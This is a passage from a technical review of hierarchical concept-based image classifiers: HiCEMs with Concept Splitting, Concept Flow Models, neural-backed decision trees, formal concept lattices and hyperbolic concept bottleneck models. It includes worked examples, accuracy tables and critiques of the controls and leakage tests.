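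They also tested autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values on real language models. These scored 0.69 at detecting known concepts from a few features, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The same check would be easy to run on Concept Splitting. If random features matched the bank almost as well as trained ones, a match would still show that the CEM's vectors contain information about onions, but not that the autoencoder had discovered onions as a distinct concept, because the match would come mostly from using the bank to select features.

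In a test with ideal vectors, where one number stood for each digit, Concept Splitting recovered the digits almost perfectly. The method can therefore work when a CEM stores sub-concepts cleanly. The lower scores with real CEM vectors suggest that the vectors mix the digits with other information.

The bank also determines what the HiCEM can learn. In these experiments, the bank's sub-concepts are the ones that Hill and colleagues expected and had true labels for. Someone with only coarse labels would have no bank and would have to inspect thousands of features to decide which to keep. The experiments show that useful sub-concepts are among the candidates, but not how easily a person could find them.

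### Sub-concept or class?

A feature can match a bank concept by recognising classes. CUB's cleaned labels depend only on the species, so a feature that recognised the right set of species would match "red belly" perfectly. Saralajew and colleagues found that a simple classifier could correctly name the species of 75% of birds from a CEM's vectors alone, so the vectors contain enough information for this. The animal attributes have the same problem because they also describe whole classes.

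The kitchens should be a better test because their labels describe individual pictures, but the recipe still determines some of those labels. Only three of the ten recipes use onions (vegetable pasta, risotto and chilli), and the only other recipe with vegetables is chips, which uses potatoes. Among pictures with vegetables, the label "onion" therefore applies to every dish except chips, so a feature could match it without detecting an onion. Apples are a stronger test because fruit salads and smoothies contain a random selection of fruit.

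Researchers can use PseudoKitchens to test whether a model detects onions or infers them from the recipe. They could hide the pixels that show the onions and see whether the "onion" score falls. They could also generate a risotto without onions, a combination that never occurs in the training data. A model that had learned to recognise recipes would still report onions.

### What people thought of the sub-concepts

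Hill and colleagues had no concept bank for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so they asked people instead. They ran Concept Splitting on 55 coarse concepts, such as "plant" and "vehicle", from an existing hierarchy of English words. To name a sub-concept, they trained a simple classifier to recognise its images from CLIP's numerical features, applied the classifier to CLIP's representations of 20,000 common words, and chose the highest-scoring word.

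Twenty volunteers, mostly students, colleagues, friends and relatives, judged whether the sub-concept's name was an example of the parent's name. They said yes in 61% of cases and called the two names the same in another 7%. For randomly chosen words, they answered yes or the same in only 4% of cases. They also judged whether an image showed the named sub-concept, and said yes for 55% of the images that Concept Splitting had labelled with it, compared with 1% of random images.

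Both differences are large, but the random controls were easy to beat. Even a random handful of vehicle photographs would probably receive a name like "car", which is an example of a vehicle. A harder control for the image question would use other photographs of the same parent concept. If the sub-concept is "ships", it would test whether the images labelled "ships" show ships more often than other vehicle photographs do.

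The volunteers also rejected 39% of the labelled images. Some of these errors may come from the automatic naming, which can give an unsuitable word to a sensible group of images. Either way, users would often see a name that did not fit the picture.

### Corrections that help and corrections that harm

On the datasets with a bank, Hill and colleagues replaced predicted sub-concepts with their true values and checked whether the final answers improved. Accuracy generally rose as they corrected more sub-concepts, although correcting some had no effect and correcting others slightly reduced accuracy. On birds and kitchens, accuracy rose more in the HiCEM than in the flat CEM trained on the same labels, which is the best evidence for the hierarchical design. Corrections could also reduce accuracy in the HiCEM without sub-concept labels, so the discovered labels make the sub-concepts more useful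 to correct.

The Deep-HiCEM results were less consistent. Many corrections improved accuracy, but some had no effect and others reduced it, particularly on Kitchens-2. Hill and colleagues suggest that errors or biases in the discovered labels are responsible, and leave the question for later work. Correcting the original coarse concepts worked as well as it did in the simpler models.

Their explanation is plausible because the model learns from the discovered labels, while the corrections come from the bank. Suppose a feature is matched to "green apple" but also responds to green peppers. The final classifier learns to treat the feature as evidence of either. When someone correctly sets the feature to "absent" because there are no green apples, the classifier also loses its evidence of the peppers. Making the corrections with the discovered labels instead of the true ones could separate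 this problem from others. If accuracy then rose, the mismatch between feature and name would be the likely cause.

Correcting a concept may also improve a model's answer for reasons unrelated to that concept. Parisini and colleagues found that in some CEMs, including those trained on birds, the vector for a concept's true state contained more information about the class than the vector for the opposite state, which they attribute to the random corrections during training. Correcting a concept in such a model improves the answer partly by selecting the vector with more information about the class. HiCEMs use the same training procedure, so a correction to "red belly" might help even if the extra information has nothing to do with the belly.

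## Concepts placed along a tree of classes

Hill and colleagues arrange the concepts in levels. In Concept Flow Models, Wang and Paschke instead arrange the classes in a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. They do this to keep irrelevant concepts out of each choice and to make accuracy depend more on what the concepts mean.

### Building the tree

The model uses CLIP to turn each picture into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. Wang and Paschke leave CLIP unchanged and build the rest of the model on top of it, without human concept labels.

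The method first averages the embeddings of each class's training images. A clustering algorithm then merges the two closest classes into a group and keeps merging the closest classes or groups until all the classes are in one group. For ten classes, this gives a tree with nine branching points, or nodes.

A tree with many nodes leaves few concepts for each one. Wang and Paschke therefore remove the nodes that join very similar groups and attach their branches to the node above. In most experiments they kept only four nodes. A tree with k classes and m nodes has k + m − 1 branches, so four nodes have an average of about three branches each with ten classes, and about 51 with the 200 bird species in CUB. The bird tree has only a few broad groups, and at some nodes the model still has to choose among dozens of branches.

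GPT-4.1 names each group after reading the list of classes in it. The names play no part in calculating a prediction.

A language model also proposes concepts for each class, such as "pointed ears". Wang and Paschke discard near-duplicates and phrases that contain a class name. The candidates for a node are the remaining phrases for all the classes below it. For the main accuracy tests, Wang and Paschke reused phrases published with Labo, an earlier model with a single layer of concepts, so that both models' concepts came from the same list.

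A logistic regression helps choose among the candidate phrases. It learns to classify the training images by their similarity to each phrase in CLIP's space, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Each node keeps the phrases with the largest total weights, and nodes with more branches keep more of them.

### From concepts to a class

Let z be the image embedding, scaled to length 1, and let the rows of C_v be the scaled embeddings of the concepts at node v. The product zC_vᵀ is a list of similarities, one per concept. Trainable weights W_v turn these into one score per branch, and the probability of taking branch j is

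p(v → j) = softmax(zC_vᵀW_v / T_v)ⱼ.

The temperature T_v, which the model also learns, controls how sharply the node favours the highest score. The score for class l is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned calibration factor b_l:

p(l) = b_l · ∏ p(v → j).

Suppose the first node has two concepts, "fur texture" and "side doors", and a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.28 and 0.18 to them. "Fur texture" has a weight of 5 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and "side doors" has a weight of 0 for animals and 5 for vehicles. The scores are 1.4 for animals and 0.9 for vehicles. If the temperature is 0.2, dividing by it gives 7 and 4.5, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08.

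At the animal node, the photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "whisker pads" and 0.24 to "long muzzle". If "whisker pads" has a weight of 5 for cat and "long muzzle" has a weight of 5 for dog, the scores are 1.35 for cat and 1.20 for dog. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.82 for cat and 0.18 for dog. With b set to 1, the final probability of "cat" is 0.92 × 0.82, or about 0.76.

The similarities in this example differ by only 0.10 at the first node and 0.03 at the second, but the weights and temperatures turn these differences into confident choices. The similarity of 0.24 for "long muzzle" does not mean the cat has a long muzzle.

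Training rewards a high probability for the correct class and does not supervise each branch separately. When Wang and Paschke added supervision at every node, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 92.3% to 91.1%.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, introduced a measure of how many concepts a model uses per class. If W_F holds the weights from k concepts to C classes, the number of effective concepts is

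NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[(W_F)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class.

They were concerned about leakage, and their theorem shows why a model with enough concepts can be accurate even if the concepts are meaningless. Suppose the embedding has d dimensions, the model scores it on k random concepts, and w is the weight vector of any linear classifier that uses the embedding directly. The best linear classifier that uses only the k scores can imitate the first one with an expected squared error of at most

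λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. Each random concept measures the embedding along one direction. Once there are as many random directions as dimensions, the scores almost certainly contain everything in the embedding, and a linear step can recover it.

Limiting the number of effective concepts makes this harder. With CLIP embeddings and five effective concepts per class, a random concept layer was 67.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% for VLG-CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to find them in the training images. But on CUB, with a different image network, the gap was smaller, with the random layer at 68.9% and VLG-CBM at 75.8%. So using few effective concepts does not guarantee that their meaning matters.

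De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out another drawback of limiting the number of concepts per class. With three classes and a limit of five concepts each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, even if different pictures of the same class call for different ones. They instead count the concepts needed to account for, say, 95% of the total contribution to a single decision. Even under this limit, models with random words as concepts were far more accurate than chance.

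### Why a tree should resist random concepts

Wang and Paschke argue that a tree makes random concepts less useful. A model with a single layer of concepts, which they call flat, needs a number of random concepts proportional to the embedding's dimension d to keep the classes separable. In a tree, a concept at one node is not available at another, so each of the m nodes needs its own set. If each set needs exactly d concepts, a flat model on these CLIP embeddings needs 512 random concepts and a four-node tree needs 2,048.

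Meaningful concepts should not have this problem. If a few of them are enough to separate the branches at each node, the tree can match a flat model's training accuracy while each class uses only the concepts on its own path. If R concepts are spread evenly over m nodes, a class whose path has ℓ nodes uses ℓR/m concepts instead of R.

The argument assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using CLIP's embeddings, but on new images of birds, a linear classifier without concepts is only 71.7% accurate. It also assumes that random concepts are equally likely to point in any direction, but in the experiments they were phrases of one to five dictionary words, some of which describe visible things.

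The claim that every node needs about d random concepts is the weakest step, and Wang and Paschke support it only informally. The theorem by Srivastava and colleagues shows that d concepts are enough, but doesn't rule out that fewer would work. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, proved that the number of random directions sufficient to keep two classes separable depends on the gap between them and the number of examples, but not on d. Their bound is too loose to give a useful number here, since for 40,000 images and a fairly wide gap it gives thousands of directions, more than CLIP's 512 dimensions. But it suggests that a node separating two very different groups, such as animals and vehicles, might need far fewer random concepts than a flat model separating every class at once.

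The argument also does not establish whether a meaningful concept responds to what its name describes. For example, "fur texture" could respond to indoor backgrounds, and the tree would still satisfy the conditions.

### Tests with random phrases

On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke gave a flat model and a four-node tree the same total number of random phrases:

| Random phrases in total | Flat model (%) | Tree (%) |
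|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| 32 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 89.8 | 76.0 |
| 128 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| 512 | 92.6 | 90.4 |

The tree does much worse when phrases are scarce, as the argument implies. But both models need far fewer than 512 random concepts per layer or node. The flat model was about 90% accurate with 64 concepts, as was the tree with 128 at each node.

The gap nearly disappeared when each node had as many phrases as the whole flat model. With 64 phrases in each, the tree was 88.9% accurate and the flat model 89.7%. Random concepts therefore give the tree lower accuracy than the flat model mainly because each node has few of them. As expected, accuracy also depended on the number of nodes. With 60 phrases in total, it fell from 88.4% with one node to 71.9% with four and 54.1% with all nine.

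A penalty on the weights can make a flat model sparse without a tree. With 60 random phrases, this penalty reduced accuracy to between 84.5% and about 38%, depending on its strength. Wang and Paschke point out that the penalised model can still use vehicle concepts to recognise cats.

### Results on six datasets

The next table compares the tree with Labo when both use meaningful concepts. UCF101 contains still frames from videos of human actions, and TinyImageNet and ImageNet contain photographs of many kinds of objects. The last column gives the average number of effective concepts.

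| Dataset | Linear classifier, no concepts (%) | Flat, random phrases (%) | Tree, random phrases (%) | Labo (%) | Tree (%) | Effective concepts, Labo / tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 89.2 | 76.5 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 58 / 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 184 / 55 |
| UCF101 | 95.0 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 191 / 46 |
| CUB | 71.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 65.1 | 65.7 | 358 / 109 |
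| TinyImageNet | 75.3 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 369 / 92 |
| ImageNet | 73.0 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 868 / 339 |

The tree is at least as accurate as Labo on every dataset and uses far fewer effective concepts. Part of the difference in concept count arises because Wang and Paschke trained the flat models in this comparison without a sparsity penalty.

The figure of 7 for CIFAR-10 also looks too low for a whole path. Wang and Paschke's rule for dividing up the concepts gives each node on that dataset about seven or more, so a class below two nodes should have at least 14. The 7 may be an average per node.

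They also compared the tree with another flat model, applying a sparsity penalty to both and matching the number of effective concepts. With five concepts, the tree was 90.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the flat model 85.9%. With three, the figures were 90.6% and 84.4%. This is the best evidence that the tree adds something beyond sparsity, provided the counts are comparable between the two models.

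When random phrases replace the meaningful concepts, the tree keeps between 72% and 96% of its accuracy, with the highest share on ImageNet. Park uses a stricter test, in which a model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance, or 10% on CIFAR-10, when trained on shuffled concept values. The tree's 76.5% accuracy with random phrases is not directly comparable, because a random phrase still has a real similarity to the picture, whereas a shuffled value belongs to a different picture. Even so, the tree can be right about three times out of four while giving explanations that are useless to a reader.

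Wang and Paschke measure the benefit of meaningful concepts by the relative gain over random ones. On CIFAR-10 the gain is 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for Labo. Meaning may not account for the whole gain, because the regression also selects the most useful of the meaningful phrases, while the random phrases appear to have been simply drawn at random. In a separate experiment, a tree was 81.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 with phrases picked at random from the meaningful ones, and 92.3% accurate with phrases picked by the regression. Random phrases gave 76.5%, so most of the improvement there seems to come from selection. On CUB, accuracy was 47.1% with random phrases, 57.5% with meaningful phrases picked at random and 65.8% with those picked by the regression, so being about birds matters slightly more than selection. A fairer control would let the same regression choose from the 30,000 random phrases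 that Wang and Paschke generated.

### Neural-backed decision trees

Wang and Paschke's method builds on neural-backed decision trees, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) introduced in *NBDT*. The last layer of an ordinary image classifier has one list of weights per class. Wan and colleagues cluster these lists into a tree and assign each group the average of its classes' weights. At each node, the model compares the image's features with the weights of each branch and turns the results into probabilities. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, as in a Concept Flow Model.

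These trees are about as accurate as the original networks. On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 97.55% and the original network 97.62%. The figures were 83.0% and 82.1% on CIFAR-100, and 76.6% and 77.2% on ImageNet.

However, their nodes contain no concepts. A reader can see that the model classified a picture as "animal" rather than "vehicle", but not which properties of the picture led to that result. Wang and Paschke add those properties, which lowers accuracy. When they removed the concepts from their model, its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 72.1% on CUB and from 85.4% to 93.7% on UCF101. The higher figures are close to those of a linear classifier, so nearly all of the tree's loss of accuracy comes from the limited set of concepts, not from the branching.

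### A wrong turn near the root

Concept Flow Models multiply the branch probabilities along every path through the tree and compare the products. A model that follows only the most likely branch at each node can't recover from a mistake at the first node. Wan and colleagues found that comparing every path works better. On TinyImageNet, one of their trees was 63.8% accurate when it compared every path and 61.6% accurate when it followed only the most likely branches.

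Suppose the first node gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.45 for "animal" and 0.55 for "vehicle". If the animal node gives "cat" 0.9, the final probability of "cat" is 0.41. If the vehicle node's highest probability is 0.4, for "truck", the final probability of "truck" is 0.22. The model therefore answers "cat" despite the first node's mistake. It could not recover from a more confident mistake, since a probability of 0.02 for "animal" would limit "cat" to at most 0.02.

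The same example shows that a prediction can depend partly on concepts outside its path in the tree. If the vehicle node gave "truck" 0.9 instead of 0.4, the final probability of "truck" would be 0.50, and the model would predict "truck" instead of "cat", although no vehicle concept lies on the path to "cat". An explanation that shows only the winning path would omit this dependence.

The path can still help to locate an error. Wang and Paschke describe a picture of a parking meter that their model classified as a reel. The model was certain that the picture showed an object or structure, and almost certain of "reel" at the end. It was uncertain at the node between, where it gave "everyday objects and apparel" 69% and "structures and vehicles" 31%.

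Wan and colleagues tested whether people can use such paths to catch mistakes. Participants saw explanations for three pictures and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's decisions, and in 87 of 600 when they saw heatmaps of the important pixels. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree helped only a little, and the heatmaps seem to have misled people.

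In another survey by Wan and colleagues, people classified very blurry pictures and saw conflicting answers from a tree and an ordinary network. They agreed with the tree 52% of the time, although it was right about only 30% of the pictures. The researchers present this as evidence that people trusted the tree more. It also means that people often accepted wrong answers when these came with a plausible sequence of steps.

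### What the groups are called and what they contain

A tree built from embeddings groups classes that have similar embeddings, and these groups may differ from the ones experts use. This can be an advantage. Birds are closer to cats than to aeroplanes in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, but photographs of birds and aeroplanes both tend to show sky. Wan and colleagues found that a tree built from network weights was 77.1% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.1% for one based on WordNet.

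The groups may also make little sense. One of the less accurate networks that Wan and colleagues tested put aeroplanes, cats and frogs together. Accuracy is only a weak indicator of such problems. When Wang and Paschke grouped the classes at random, their model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, but from 65.8% to 60.4% on CUB.

When a language model names a group, the name is usually plausible but can be wrong. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, the model correctly identifies a belted kingfisher after placing it in a group called "Songbirds & Passerines". Kingfishers are neither, so the path to the correct answer includes a false statement about the bird.

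The concepts can be wrong too. For a painted bunting, the strongest concept at the first node was "songbird vocal sac presence", although vocal sacs belong to frogs, and the model took that branch with a probability of 100%. For a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, the concepts at the first node included "child-sized cleaning tool", probably because of the word "clean" in the lift's name. Wang and Paschke attribute such errors to CLIP, which compares a phrase with the whole picture without checking for the feature in a particular place.

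These examples show at most three concepts per step, but the bird tree has about 100 concepts per node. Srivastava and colleagues found that a short list of concepts can misrepresent a model. When they kept only the five most heavily weighted concepts for each bird species, 81% of Labo's predictions changed. Running the same check at each node of the tree would show whether the displayed concepts are enough to explain which branch the model took.

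Wan and colleagues also test the names of groups by checking whether pictures of classes the model never saw in training go down the branch the names imply. At a node named "animal or vehicle", 80% to 95% of these pictures did. The test can also expose reliance on the background. One of their trees sent 88% of seashore pictures towards the vehicles, apparently because ships appear on blue water. For the bird tree, photographs of kingfisher species missing from CUB would show whether the branch called "Songbirds & Passerines" separates songbirds from other birds or follows some other visual similarity.

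## Ordering general concepts above specific ones with lattices and hyperbolic space

A tree gives each class a single place, so a penguin can go under birds or under Antarctic animals, but not both. Two systems order concepts without this limit. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, compute the order from a table of each class's attributes. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, take it from the positions that a vision-language model learned for words and images.

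### Formal concepts in a small table

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille and others developed in the 1980s, starts from a table of objects and their attributes. The systems described so far call these attributes concepts, but a "formal concept" is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes.

The table below comes from *Non-monotonic Extensions to Formal Concept Analysis via Object Preferences* (Carr, Leisegang and colleagues, 2024), but omits the attribute "southern". All four animals have this attribute, and removing an attribute that every object has does not change the order (*Ordered Sets for Data Analysis*, a 2019 textbook).

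| | Northern | Flies | Antarctic | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | × | | × | |
| Duck | × | × | | × |
| Robin | × | × | | × |
| Penguin | | | × | × |

Let A′ be the attributes shared by every animal in a set A, and let B′ be the animals that have every attribute in a set B. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if A′ = B and B′ = A, so neither set can grow without the other shrinking.

We can find one by starting from "flies". The duck and the robin fly, and they share three attributes: northern, flies and bird. The next step is to ask which of the four animals have all three attributes. The answer is again the duck and the robin, so the two sets form a formal concept. The pair ({duck, robin}, {flies}) does not, because it leaves out attributes that both animals share. Starting from "bird" instead gives the duck, the robin and the penguin, which share nothing else. Repeating this for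 every combination of attributes gives eight formal concepts:

| Level | Animals | Attributes they share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All four | None |
| 2 | Orca, duck, robin | Northern |
| 2 | Duck, robin, penguin | Bird |
| 2 | Orca, penguin | Antarctic |
| 1 | Duck, robin | Northern, flies, bird |
| 1 | Orca | Northern, Antarctic |
| 1 | Penguin | Antarctic, bird |
| 0 | None | All four |

One formal concept is more general than another if it contains all of the other's animals and more. The formal concept with every animal is at the top. "Northern", "bird" and "Antarctic" are directly below it, and each formal concept at level 1 is below two of these. The penguin, for example, is below both "bird" and "Antarctic". Any two formal concepts have a nearest common one above them and a nearest common one below, which makes the order a lattice.

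The lattice describes only the animals in the table. Everything that flies in this table is a bird, but adding a bat would make that rule false. A single exception breaks such a rule, so "birds fly" already fails because of the penguin. Carr and colleagues propose ranking objects by how typical they are, so that a rule has to hold only for the most typical ones.

### Matching levels to layers

The early layers of an image network tend to respond to general features such as texture, and later layers to details that separate classes. Vemuri and colleagues use the lattice to decide which attributes the network should learn at which depth. Their objects are classes, such as "black swan", so every image of a class has the same attributes. The attributes came from experts for the 50 animal classes in AwA2, and from the language model GPT-3 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100.

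The number of formal concepts can double with every class added, but real tables produce far fewer than the maximum. The AwA2 lattice has 64,315 concepts on 26 levels, and the ImageNet100 lattice has 1,593 on 10. Each takes less than a minute to compute.

To match the lattice's levels to the network's blocks, or groups of layers, the researchers measure how well each block separates the classes. They cluster the images by their features at that block, using as many clusters as there are classes, and compute the average number of different classes per cluster. This average is high in early blocks, where the features mix classes together, and lower in later ones. They also compute the average number of classes per formal concept at each level of the lattice, then assign the level to the earliest block whose average is no higher than the level's.

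In the small lattice, the averages are 2.67 animals at level 2 and 1.33 at level 1. If a network's last three blocks had averages of 3.4, 2.5 and 1.2, level 2 would match the second of these blocks (2.5) and level 1 would match the last (1.2).

Each chosen block gets a layer that predicts every attribute found at its level. At level 2 these are northern, bird and Antarctic, and level 1 adds "flies". A classifier then uses the predicted attributes to score the classes. The general classifier learns to recognise a group, made up of all the classes that share a formal concept with the true class at that level. The last classifier learns the class itself. Training minimises

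α · attribute errors + β · group errors + class error,

where α and β are usually 0.01.

The general layer also affects the final decision. The final score for a class is the specific layer's score multiplied by the probability that the general layer gave that class. A score of 4 becomes 3.6 if the probability is 0.9, but 0.4 if it is 0.1.

These groups may not narrow the choice. At level 2, the penguin shares "bird" with the duck and the robin, and "Antarctic" with the orca, so its group contains all four animals. A class with unusual attributes can instead have an empty group. If the table also had a camel whose only attribute was "hump", its formal concept would be at level 1, directly below the top. No formal concept at level 2 would contain the camel, so its group there would be empty, and the general layer would learn to rule out camels in pictures of camels.

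### Accuracy of the lattice-guided model

Vemuri and colleagues compared their model with ten others. The table shows some of these, along with a simpler version of their model that puts all the lattice's attribute layers at the end of the network. The stochastic model is a concept bottleneck model that also learns how concepts vary together.

| Model | ImageNet100 (%) | AwA2 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
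|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 88.3 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 86.5 | 93.1 | 77.3 |
| Stochastic model | 86.0 | 90.4 | 79.1 |
| Lattice levels at the end | 88.4 | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| Lattice levels at different depths | 91.9 | 92.1 | 79.5 |

Placing the levels at different depths rather than at the end improved accuracy by about four points on ImageNet100 and AwA2 but reduced it by three on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet100, the gain seems to come mostly from multiplying the scores. Without that step, accuracy was 88.2%, the same as for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

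To test whether the order matters, the researchers trained a model that received a wrong group half the time. Its accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91% to 29%. But a version trained without attribute or group labels also scored 29%, although ordinary networks classify these images well without such labels. The design therefore seems hard to train without reliable guidance, so the drop is weak evidence that this particular order helps. A better control would use meaningless groups that stay the same throughout training.

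### Corrections at general and specific layers

A general layer gives people a second place to correct the model. Mistaking a dog for an elephant probably means a general attribute is wrong, while mistaking it for a cat suggests that a specific one is. Vemuri and colleagues choose where to intervene by finding the deepest layer at which the true class is still in the predicted group. On four sets of misclassified ImageNet100 images, correcting the chosen layer worked better than correcting the last one. Over the whole test set, correcting the general layer also raised accuracy more per correction than correcting the last layer. The researchers plot these gains as curves and do not state an average gain per correction.

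The lattice determines which attributes each layer learns, but it does not keep the layers' predictions consistent. Correcting an attribute at the general layer changes only the scores for groups of classes. The image features continue to the next block unchanged, and the last layer predicts its own attributes from them, including the general ones. If a person sets "bird" to 1 at the general layer, the last layer can still give "bird" a probability of 0.1.

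The attribute scores also seem to encode information beyond the attributes themselves. When the researchers trained the attribute layers and classifiers separately, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.9% to 77.5%. They blame the drop on errors that build up from layer to layer, but leakage, which joint training encourages, could also explain it.

Attribute accuracy on ImageNet100 was 88.5%. A class has 18 of the 700 attributes on average, so a model that answered "absent" every time would be right about 97% of the time on the full list. If the reported figure is a plain share of correct answers, the attribute predictions are poor. Raising α to 1 increased attribute accuracy to 95% but lowered class accuracy to about 88%. In the knee X-ray study, too, a joint model with a concept weight of 0.01 predicted the answer well but responded badly to corrections.

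Vemuri and colleagues ran their own leakage test, comparing the lattice with a hierarchy generated by GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the table of classes and attributes and asked it for a general set of attributes, a specific set and groups of classes. Models built on this hierarchy were about as accurate as those built on the lattice. But when the researchers switched off 1% of the attributes at random, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the lattice and only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They take the small drop as evidence of leakage, since the model's accuracy hardly seemed to depend on its attributes.

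The 31-point drop in accuracy is at least as worrying. Only about one image in six has any of the seven attributes, out of 700, that were switched off. If the model used only the attributes present in each image, accuracy should have fallen by no more than about 17 points. Some of the loss may come from low scores for absent attributes, which should carry no information beyond "absent".

### Hyperbolic space and entailment cones

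Uyterlinde and colleagues use hyperbolic space to order their concepts, without needing a table of classes and attributes. Hyperbolic space has much more room far from the centre than ordinary flat space does.

Trees need this room because their number of nodes can grow exponentially with depth. If every node has three children, a tree has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, nodes ten steps from the root. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, so the nodes would be crowded together. On a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, circumference grows exponentially with the radius, and the same circle has a circumference of 2π sinh(10), or about 69,000. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (Le, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes hyperbolic space as a continuous version of a tree.

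Distance alone does not determine which of two concepts is more general. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) therefore gives each point a cone that opens away from the centre. Everything inside the cone of "animal" counts as an animal. More general concepts lie closer to the centre and have wider cones. The cones are nested, as *Modeling Heterogeneous Hierarchies with Relation-specific Hyperbolic Cones* (2021) explains, so if "dog" is inside the cone of "animal", everything inside the cone of "dog" is too.

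Uyterlinde and colleagues use HyCoCLIP, an existing vision-language model, without changing it. The model was trained on 20 million image-text pairs so that the cones of general items contain more specific items. They get the concepts from GPT-3, which lists features, broader categories and typical surroundings for each class. They then remove the most general concepts, such as "object", which apply to almost every image.

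Let r be the length of a concept's vector, which increases with distance from the centre. Half the opening angle of its cone is

ω = arcsin(2K / (√κ · r)),

where κ is the strength of the curvature, here 0.1, and K is a constant, here 0.04. If "animal" has an r of 0.3, its half-angle is 57°. If "dog" has an r of 0.4, its half-angle is 39°.

Now draw one line from the concept straight outwards and another to the image. The image lies inside the cone if the angle φ between these lines is smaller than ω. The concept's activation is

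a = max(0, η − φ/ω).

With η = 1, a concept would be active only for images inside its cone. The researchers set η to 1.4 for CIFAR-100 and SUN397 (a set of scene photographs) and to 1.5 for ImageNet, so a concept can be active for an image well outside its cone. For example, at η = 1.4, a picture at 40° from "animal" and 47° from "dog" has an activation of 0.70 for "animal" and 0.20 for "dog", even though it is outside the cone of "dog".

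A classifier with few non-zero weights then computes the class from the activations.

The researchers used WordNet, a hierarchy of English words, to choose η. They measured φ/ω for pairs such as "Persian cat" and "cat" and for random pairs, then looked for the value that best separated the two groups. The groups overlapped, so any value misses some true pairs and accepts some false ones. This method worked badly for SUN397, so they tuned η on held-out images instead.

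### Accuracy with few concepts

The main comparison is with label-free concept bottleneck models (labeled "flat" in the table), which score each concept by the ordinary similarity between an image and a phrase. The table shows accuracy with ten effective concepts per class and with the best number of concepts.

| Dataset and concepts | Flat, CLIP, 20 million pairs (%) | Flat, HyCoCLIP (%) | Hyperbolic, HyCoCLIP (%) | Flat, CLIP, 400 million pairs (%) |
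|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten | 48.9 | 34.6 | 54.4 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-100, best | 67.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| SUN397, ten | 53.4 | 44.2 | 58.3 | 48.0 |
| SUN397, best | 70.5 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| ImageNet, ten | 15.3 | 15.5 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| ImageNet, best | 55.3 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 73.8 |
| Birds (CUB), ten | 11.0 | 4.3 | 20.8 | 16.4 |
| Birds (CUB), best | 41.8 | 28.1 | 45.3 | 55.0 |

The HyCoCLIP columns use the same underlying model, so the difference between them comes from how the concepts are scored. The hyperbolic scores help most when the classifier may use only a few concepts. Without that limit, their advantage on SUN397 and ImageNet shrinks to 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the flat model's strongest scores did not improve its accuracy, and with five concepts accuracy fell from 39.7% to 25.0%. The hyperbolic model's advantage therefore does not come from having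 fewer active concepts.

The hyperbolic model also needs fewer labelled images. With 1% of CIFAR-100's training images, or about five per class, it was 43.4% accurate with 20 effective concepts, compared with 30.2% for a flat CLIP model. With 10% of the images, the figures were 54.7% and 45.9%. The flat model needed all the images to reach 55.4%.

The hyperbolic model did better on birds than flat models trained on the same amount of data, but its accuracy was still low. Telling similar species apart depends on details such as the colour of the feathers under the tail. None of these details is a more specific kind of another, so ordering them from general to specific helps little.

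The exponential growth of hyperbolic space probably does not explain these gains. Uyterlinde and colleagues mention that if K were 0.1, every concept would have the widest possible cone. By their formula, every concept therefore has an r below about 0.63. With a curvature of only −0.1, a circle of that radius is less than 1% longer than it would be on a flat plane, so the concepts all lie in an almost flat region. The learned distances from the centre and the one-directional scores are more likely explanations, and both could exist in flat space. The researchers say that they have not fully separated the effect of the geometry from that of the scoring rule.

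### Are parents active when their children are?

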